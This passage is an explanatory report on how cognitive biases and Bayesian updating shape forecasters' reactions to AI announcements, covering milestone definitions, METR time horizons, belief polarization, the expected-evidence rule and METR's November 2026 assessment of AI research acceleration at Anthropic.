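# How cognitive biases shape the reading of AI announcements and the updating of AI timelines

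## Timeline forecasts and the announcements that move them

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone, such as being able to do all AI research without people. Researchers, professional forecasters and commentators publish timelines and revise them when someone releases new evidence, such as a model, a benchmark score or an evaluator's report. In this report, an announcement is any such public release, and an update is the change it makes in a forecaster's probabilities. Two people can read the same announcement and update in opposite directions. Observers often attribute this to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people look for, weigh and remember evidence. They are sometimes right, but it is hard to tell without knowing what each person was forecasting and what the announcement contained.

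### What a timeline states

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by date t. The timeline is the whole curve, but people usually quote a single point on it. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, and "30% by 2028" is another point. The most likely year, or mode, is the year in which F rises the most.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with another 40% spread thinly over later decades and 10% for "never". She can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year, that there is a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, that her median is 2030, and that the milestone probably won't arrive in 2027 (an 84% chance). All four statements describe the same forecast, but a journalist who heard only the first would write a very different headline from one who heard only the last.

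The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In January 2026 it had to correct press reports about its forecast dates. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group explained that it had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027, and it listed its medians and its most likely years separately.

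Medians also exaggerate small differences. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest revision, said in November that the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would likely arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) answered that he put it under 50%, "but not so far under". If the first view means 55% and the second 45%, one median falls in 2027 and the other later, though the probabilities differ by only ten points. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Someone who expects a slowdown will give a later date even if they agree about the technology.

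### Which event the date belongs to

*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) opened with three alarmed quotations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a phase in which AI rapidly improves AI. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These quotations are about three different events, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the other two, even though together they read like one shared forecast.

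"AGI" has no fixed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses it for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder to achieve. Forecasters who want to avoid this ambiguity name narrower milestones.

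| Milestone | What has to happen | A published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | An AI passes the capability thresholds written into a question on the forecasting site Metaculus | Estimates for the weak and strong versions fell from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025 (Sarma and colleagues) |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030, in April 2026 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
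| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047, survey of AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) |
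| Full automation of labour | Machines do all human work, which on the RAND reading takes economic deployment as well as capability | Median 2116, same survey (Sarma and colleagues) |

The forecasts in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Wording may explain part of that gap, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement either. The RAND review finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

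### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys reach the most people. The 2047 and 2116 medians come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. A year earlier, the same questions produced medians of 2060 and 2164. Because these best-known survey figures predate the announcements of 2025 and 2026, they can't show how researchers reacted to them.

Panels are smaller. An organiser recruits subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and can ask how particular evidence would change their probabilities. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study of this sort. On Metaculus, members of the public enter probabilities and revise them whenever they like, and the site combines them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing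 power fall in the 2030s.

Modelling groups write their assumptions as equations and calculate dates from them. The AI Futures Project is the most useful group to follow because it publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December rebuild of its model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had, in large part because the modellers now expected less help from AI before that point. The revision came from a changed assumption rather than a new AI system. In April 2026, the dates moved about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. In November, Eli Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

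The rest are individual commentators, including Cotra and Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the sceptics Gary Marcus and Ramez Naam. These people read each other. The AI Futures modellers have built on METR's measurements and give a little weight to what AI company researchers predict. So when five forecasters agree on a date, there may be fewer than five independent judgements behind it.

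### Kinds of announcement

An announcement's value as evidence depends partly on who chose its contents. In a launch claim, the company chooses everything. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update cites Anthropic's claim that its coding product had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic gave the figure while announcing a funding round. It may well be accurate, but Anthropic chose which figure to release and when.

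The company has less control over benchmark scores, because an outsider often writes the test, though it can still choose which scores to publish. Scores also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years (the top models get nearly everything right) and that test questions from widely used suites have leaked into training data.

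A system card is a long technical document that a company publishes with a model, describing what the model can do and what could go wrong. The company runs most of the tests and writes the text, but the card often includes facts that the launch post leaves out. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card, six weeks before an outside report on the same subject startled people. Companies also publish risk reports, and outsiders can at least check the reasoning in those. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on model use.

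Evaluators such as METR choose their own tests and draw their own conclusions, at least for models already on sale, but access to a company's internal systems comes with conditions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

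Companies have recently begun to release internal data. In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its coding agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce these numbers. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved.

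### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two measures turn up in nearly every argument about timelines. The first, METR's time horizon, converts test results into a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure: estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, run the AI agent on the tasks, then fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write that curve is

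P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is always shorter; with b = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% figure. The hours are the human's. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the AI runs for twelve hours, or that it can replace a person for that long.

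METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the headline from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

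The error bars on such figures can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The suite then contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, complaining that people read too much into the graph.

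Still, it is easy to see why forecasters like the method. If the horizon is now H, the milestone needs a horizon of H*, and the doubling time is d, then on a plain exponential the wait is d × log₂(H*/H). An announcement can change any of the three. In the April revision, new measurements led Kokotajlo to cut d from 5.5 months to 4, which alone shortens the remaining wait by 27%. He also cut H* for the Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by a little over six months. (The group's actual model is more complicated.) The new d came mostly from METR's data, but the new H* was a personal judgement about what the data meant, and a reader less impressed by Opus 4.6 could have left it unchanged. By August the group called the uncertainty over H* a huge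 weakness of the method and wasn't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its points have no everyday unit, so the pace of change is easier to grasp than the level. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, according to the Russian article on OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points have accompanied each doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. The two measures roughly agree, but this is only limited reassurance because both rest on benchmark-style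 tasks and could be wrong about ordinary work in the same way.

### The same announcement, opposite updates

Naam thinks they are wrong in just that way. He calculates from OpenAI's internal data, with some adjustments of his own, that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, some 33 times shorter than the index-based estimates imply. He also finds that this length grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required. OpenAI concluded from the same work that the success rate had doubled in seven months. Both can be true, and together they give readers who expected little from AI inside a real laboratory reason to move their timelines earlier, but later if they had trusted the extrapolated charts.

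People have disagreed about METR's graph since it first appeared. Marcus argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that it hardly made sense, but a year later Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. The November edition offers some support for both views. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Whether these results shorten someone's timeline depends on how much of AI research they think a computer can check.

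How much a result changes a forecast depends as much on what the forecaster expected as on what they believe about the tests. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. But they were still well short of the eight hours he had thought very fast progress might produce by then. The experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on one set of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

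Apart from that pilot, which is forecasting research, the evidence here consists of AI forecasters' own published statements. These record which way forecasters moved and the reasons they gave, but they can't establish whether those reasons caused the change, and people are not especially reliable at explaining why they changed their minds. So when some forecasters move their timelines earlier after an announcement and others move theirs later, bias could explain the difference, but they may also be forecasting different milestones, have started with different expectations, or disagree about what a test measures. Telling these explanations apart requires some standard for how far the announcement should have moved each forecaster.

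## How far an announcement should move a forecast

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory that fixes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds. A forecaster who gives a hypothesis a 75% chance gives its rival the other 25%, so her odds are 3 to 1. When evidence arrives, she multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

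The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 should raise a forecaster's confidence in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

Forecaster A puts 75% on an agreed milestone arriving before 2030, and forecaster B puts 20% on it (the numbers are illustrative). These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before the evidence arrives. A company then releases a model, and both think a model this good was twice as likely to appear by now if the milestone is coming before 2030 as it was otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A's odds double from 3:1 to 6:1 (86%), and B's double from 1:4 to 2:4 (33%).

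They move in the same direction, by 11 points and 13 points, and they are still a long way apart. Neither has made a mistake. A's odds were 12 times B's before the release and they are 12 times B's after it, and that won't change while the two agree on what each new piece of evidence is worth. (Ten releases like this one would put both of them above 99%, so shared evidence does swamp a difference in priors eventually. One announcement won't do it.)

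Readers can easily forget the second half of the ratio, which is the chance of seeing the same evidence on a long timeline. Suppose a record benchmark score had a 95% chance of appearing on a short timeline and, because companies set records all the time, a 90% chance on a long one. The ratio is then only 1.06, and A should go from 75% to 76%.

Noisy measurements also pull the likelihood ratio towards 1. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher explaining these figures had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Suppose that a long-timeline view had predicted 3.5 hours and a short-timeline view 6.5. The published estimate is almost exactly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so it shouldn't have moved anyone choosing between those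 two views. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, even an estimate of 6.5 hours with an interval that wide would have favoured the short-timeline view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

### How careful forecasters can move apart

A and B agreed about what the release was worth. Real forecasters often don't, and then Bayes' rule can send them in opposite directions.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game that Smith and Jones leave in a staff lounge. Alice and Bob both glance at the board and see that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks that Jones has them and concludes that Jones is. They agree about chess and about the position, but they differ in an auxiliary belief, a side assumption that determines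 what a piece of evidence implies.

Now suppose A and B next see a modest release, and the auxiliary belief is "the company released its strongest model". A thinks this is only 20% likely, since she suspects the company keeps its best system for its own use, while B thinks it is 90% likely.

They agree on everything else. If this is the company's strongest model, the probability of a modest release was 0.2 if the milestone comes before 2030 and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the release counts against short timelines. If the company held its best model back, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the release counts slightly in favor of short timelines. This may be because a company with a powerful model in-house has more reason to sell a smaller, safer one.

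Neither forecaster knows which case applies, so each has to average over both. For A, the probability of a modest release on a short timeline is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52

and on a long timeline it is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

Her likelihood ratio is 0.52/0.44, or 1.18, so her odds rise from 3 to about 3.5 and her probability from 75% to 78%. B does the same calculation with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and gets 0.24 and 0.58, a ratio of 0.41, so his probability falls from 20% to 9%.

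The same release has driven A and B further apart, though both did the arithmetic correctly. With these numbers, anyone who gives the auxiliary belief, that this is the company's best model, less than a one-in-three chance should read a modest release as a sign of short timelines, and anyone who gives it a higher chance should read the release as a sign of long ones. If A and B had both known for certain that this was the company's best model, both would have moved down, A to 50% and B to 8%. They should therefore argue about the auxiliary belief, since they could discuss timelines at length without finding out why they reacted differently.

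An auxiliary belief can move a forecast by many months. The people whom METR times on its tasks are new to the code, and in one check such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. For this reason alone, the 2025 essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* reduced the AI systems' horizons by a factor of ten. That is about 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each adds about 23 months to a forecast. A commenter replied that knowing the code beforehand helps far less on a month-long task, and would have added only about one doubling, or seven months. The essay's author partly agreed. The two adjustments differ by about 16 months, although nobody in the exchange disputed METR's data.

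### When polarization is consistent with Bayes' rule

Belief polarization occurs when people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes surer of what they already thought. Many used to regard this as irrational by definition. Jern and colleagues worked out when it is irrational using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it.

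They allowed two people to hold different priors but required them to agree about which variables matter, how these connect, and how probable each outcome is given its causes. Then the two people can't update in opposite directions if the network contains only the hypothesis and the evidence. The same is true if a third variable affects the evidence only through the hypothesis. Two forecasters might disagree about the supply of chips, for example, but if chips affect a release only through the timeline, both forecasters should still move the same way. They can diverge when the third variable affects the evidence directly. Whether a company ships its best model, for instance, affects what the public sees whatever the true timeline is, so it can lead A and B to update in opposite directions.

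Jern and colleagues then reexamined the best-known experiment on polarization, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues imagined a reader who is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. She also thinks that researchers who are wrong tend to bend their results towards what they already believe, so she has a reason to attribute the contrary study to bias. With their numbers, reading both studies raises her confidence that the penalty deters crime from 80% to 88%, and lowers that of a reader with the opposite views from 20% to 12%. They claimed only that the published results couldn't rule out that the 1979 participants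 had reasoned this way.

To check whether that example depended on carefully chosen numbers, they also filled the networks with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each setting. Between about 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence, so it doesn't require a rare combination of assumptions.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people diverge when they should. They showed 417 online participants a chart of how common four diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the chart gave participants good reason to dismiss one of the tests, so Bayes' rule implied that they should become more certain of their first diagnosis. Among participants who had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without that prompt, the most common response in the same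 condition was to become less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair, because people leaned in the right direction on average but many got it wrong.

This is general psychology, and the participants had no stake in an imaginary patient, whereas a forecaster with a public record on AI has a stake in the forecast. *Rational Irrationality* applies the method to a live controversy, climate change, by fitting networks of this kind to experimental data to find which beliefs drive the polarization. Someone could do the same with AI forecasters by asking for their auxiliary beliefs as well as their dates.

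### The expected-evidence rule

If careful people can disagree, disagreement alone can't show bias. A better test is to ask how each forecaster would have changed their forecast if the evidence had come out the other way.

In the example, the company could have released a strong model instead of a modest one. A had put the probability of a strong release at 0.48 if the timeline was short and 0.56 if it was long, so a strong release would have lowered her probability of a short timeline to 72%. It would have raised B's to 31%.

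| | Before | Chance of a modest release | After a modest release | After a strong release | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 50% | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| B | 20% | 51% | 9% | 31% | 20% |

The last column matches the first, and it has to. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is the expected-evidence rule. Statisticians cite Goldstein (1983) for it, and many people who write about AI know it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If one outcome would raise her probability, the other must lower it. If she thinks the first outcome is very likely, it can raise her probability only a little, and the unlikely opposite must lower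 it by much more.

Yudkowsky's main illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches were said to take care to appear virtuous. They likewise took it as proof whether or not the accused showed fear in prison. Each inference might sound reasonable alone, and an observer at any one trial would hear only one of each pair. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. They call this inevitable belief reinforcement, and no set of background beliefs can make it consistent with Bayes' rule.

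Forecasters make a mistake when they count opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. Someone might shorten their AI timeline after a strong release because progress is fast, and also after a weak one because the companies must be hiding their best systems. A sceptic can make the same mistake by lengthening their timeline after a weak result because progress has stalled, and also after a strong one because the test was too easy. Either inference in each pair might be right, but not both. The view that weak releases point to short timelines is reasonable, but someone who holds it has to lengthen their timeline after a strong release.

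METR's first paper on time horizons extrapolated that within about five years, AI systems would be able to do month-long software tasks half the time. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* treated this as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but otherwise as having little to do with AGI. A commenter applied the rule in reply, pointing out that if a paper saying twenty years would have lengthened someone's timeline, a paper saying five had to shorten it, unless that person had expected something even faster. The essay's author accepted this but still thought the most aggressive forecasts looked too early. Both can be right, since a forecaster who had expected two years should lengthen their timeline on seeing five.

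It is hard to show that a forecaster has broken the rule, because only one outcome occurs and they can always claim that they would have moved the other way after a different one. Writing down the likelihoods beforehand removes that excuse. A long run of updates in one direction doesn't prove a violation. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes a reader who starts at 50% and whose average probability after the evidence is 60% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. These average to 50%, so the rule holds, but the reader will experience only one of the two cases. If AI progress is fast, honest forecasters who doubted it will repeatedly shorten their timelines. Researchers have a statistical test for probabilities that move more than they should, but it needs many forecasts from the same person.

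The rule also limits what the Bayesian networks can explain. They show how one announcement can push two people apart, but they don't account for a forecaster who can tell in January that she will be more convinced of her own side by December, whatever the companies release. Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that this kind of predictable polarization is irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, regardless of background beliefs, and he includes the work of Jern and colleagues among the accounts that don't escape the problem. Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can be rational and that the standard assumptions should be dropped. Anyone who keeps them, as this section does in its calculations, has to treat foreseeable drift as an error.

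### No news is also evidence

If an event would raise someone's probability, its failure to happen must lower it. This follows from the expected-evidence rule, but it is easy to overlook because nobody announces that nothing has happened.

Suppose A and B both think there is a 40% chance that a company will announce a striking success in automating research over the next year if the milestone is coming before 2030, and a 10% chance if it isn't. An announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would take A to 92% and B to 50%. A year without one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and should take A down to 67% and B down to 14%. Both consider a year without an announcement more likely, but it justifies a smaller update than the rare, dramatic announcement would.

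A forecaster who reacts properly to every announcement but ignores the quiet stretches will drift towards shorter timelines over the years. A sceptic who expected progress to stall by now can drift the other way if she ignores the months in which it continues, since each one is evidence against a stall.

Time passing has a similar effect on the timeline itself. The forecaster whose median was 2030 gave 16% to arrival in 2027. If 2027 ends without the milestone, she should remove that 16% and rescale the rest to total 100%. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 40%, and her median moves past 2030. Somebody comparing her two medians might easily think she had become more pessimistic about AI progress, when she has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2027.

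How far a year without announcements should move a forecast again depends on an auxiliary belief. If companies announce their successes promptly, a quiet year is considerable evidence that they had none. If they would keep a success to themselves, or an evaluator couldn't publish it, the chance of a quiet year is more similar with and without a success, so silence is weaker evidence. But a forecaster can discount silence for this reason only if they already believed before the quiet year that companies would hide a breakthrough, and they can't also treat each announcement as a full account of what the companies have.

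### Updating before the evidence arrives

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the expected-evidence rule to a pattern he had noticed in others and himself. A new model comes out, people try it, and many who hadn't been worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they expected models to improve about this much, they should have been nearly as worried beforehand.

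His essay is about the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe and not about dates, though the reasoning carries over. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today has to be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Carlsmith suspects that many people in this position would say something much lower. Asked to imagine the scary model from a distance, they feel rather little, and guess that they would go to 20%. This gives 18% overall. Then the model arrives, they see it working, and they jump to 50%. They had the information all along and didn't use it. (He wrote this years before GPT-6 Astra existed, and "scary smart" meant whatever the reader wanted it to mean.)

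He says he has made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% estimate that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied that if such systems did exist, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be much less confident than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe.

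Forecasters can test their AI timelines by asking what would change their minds and how likely it is to happen. A sceptic might say he would go to 60% on "before 2030" if he saw an AI complete a week-long research project unaided, and that there is a 70% chance he will see this within a year. His probability now should then be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If he still says 20%, he has to revise at least one of the three numbers.

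Carlsmith also notes that, in general, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their probability growing x-fold. Someone at 20%, like B, should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 40%, and at most a 25% chance to reaching 80%. If he gave more, his expected future probability would exceed his present one. This limit is loose at 20% but very strict for people who start near zero. A forecaster at 0.1% should give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1%. The limit is just as strict for people who are nearly certain, since someone at 99% gives the rival hypothesis only 1%.

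Carlsmith argues that a rational person can predict which way their forecast will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer. Their expected change is still zero, because the small chance of a large fall in confidence balances the large chance of a small rise. People can even expect to become more confident of something that probably won't happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall ahead, and 10% likely that any waterfall is deadly, so her chance of dying is 8%. A mile down the river there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%. She can foresee this without making a mistake, but the missing sign would not justify raising her estimate further,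 to 50% for example.

If someone expects to be much more convinced later, either their current estimate is too low or their later reaction will be too strong. Carlsmith recognises that the rule doesn't settle which. He mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know that once aboard they will think a crash far more likely. They shouldn't adopt that estimate now. A polished demonstration could affect a forecaster in the same way. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have more data by then, but he calls this a judgement call, and it surely depends on the case. It is much safer to defer to a reaction that will follow a month of using the model for real work than to one that will follow an afternoon of watching clips.

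He is also wary of taking the arithmetic too literally. People who give a probability on demand don't have a complete distribution over their future opinions. They may have only part of the evidence in mind at any one time, so their number can change from day to day without any news. Above all, he doesn't want anyone to keep an old estimate just to look consistent. If the old number was simply wrong, they should say "oops" and move all the way. A forecaster at METR had to do something like this in early 2026, when a new time-horizon result came out about a month after she had published predictions for the whole year. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) already calls her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The rule gave her no reason to move slowly, but it did give her a reason to ask whether her January forecast had left enough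 room for a result like that.

Carlsmith's evidence comes from the experience of AI forecasters (himself and people around him), but it is introspective. It shows that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

### Auxiliary beliefs invented afterwards

The most serious practical problem with this standard is that forecasters can make almost any reaction to an announcement look rational if they choose their auxiliary beliefs after seeing it, such as what they believe about the company's motives or the quality of the test.

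Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, traces the problem through the philosophy of science. Every experiment tests a theory together with assumptions about instruments and conditions, so when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't settle which part to blame. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

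Probability theory deals with this by dividing the blame. Suppose that a hypothesis h and an auxiliary belief a together rule out some result, that every other combination predicts the result equally well, and that the result then occurs. Gershman gives a formula, due to Strevens, for what is left of h:

P(h afterwards) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the milestone will come before 2030, and then sees a poor benchmark score. Her confidence falls only to 82% if she had given the benchmark a 50% chance of measuring the ability that matters, but to 47% if she had given it a 90% chance. So a confident person who barely changes her forecast after a bad result may be reasoning well, depending on what she thought of the benchmark before she saw the score. Gershman stresses that this needn't involve any wish to reach a particular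 conclusion.

The A and B example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose A starts with her usual 75% on short timelines but agrees with B beforehand that there is a 90% chance the company will release its strongest model. After the modest release, her forecast for short timelines should fall to 55%. She should also become slightly more suspicious that the company is holding back, since that would help explain what she saw, so her 90% should fall to 83%. If she instead decides on the day that the company was obviously holding back, and replaces the 90% with 20% as though she had always thought so, she ends up at 78% on short timelines. The 23-point difference comes from an auxiliary belief that she adopted only when she needed it to defend her forecast.

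She could also make the cruder mistake of throwing out the evidence against her altogether once she decides it is probably spurious. Jern and colleagues warn that this leads to overconfidence even where discounting the evidence was reasonable, because a careful reasoner still assigns some probability to the unwelcome result being right.

Gershman responds to the charge that auxiliary beliefs can rescue anything by saying that a new one should count only if it was already fairly probable. That is correct, but it assumes that people honestly remember what they would have said the day before. Gershman leaves open whether people are rational in the way his formulas describe, and Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks they aren't. He reads the psychological evidence as showing that people change their beliefs in ways that protect their sense of themselves. If he is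 right, Bayes' rule is still the standard for judging forecasters, but a Bayesian reconstruction of someone's update is a poor guide to what they were thinking.

When Greenblatt lengthened his timelines around the release of GPT-5, a reader on the Redwood Research blog suggested that OpenAI had never meant the model to be its most impressive, and had wanted something cheap to run that wouldn't alarm the public. This is B's auxiliary belief in reverse, and it isn't silly. Greenblatt answered that most of his update had come from 2025 as a whole rather than from that one model, which made the reader's point less important. Neither gave a probability for how likely the suggestion had seemed before the release, so nobody can calculate how much it should have reduced the update.

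## METR's report of November 2026 and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within a week, some forecasters had moved their timelines years earlier, while others said they had learned little or doubted that the measurements meant much. Several had already stated how large a speed-up they expected, so an outsider can compare their reactions with their expectations, at least roughly. The evidence here comes from what AI forecasters and companies published, as nobody ran an experiment on how people read the report.

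### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to build models), headcount and staff use of AI. They saw far more than outsiders usually do, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

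The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

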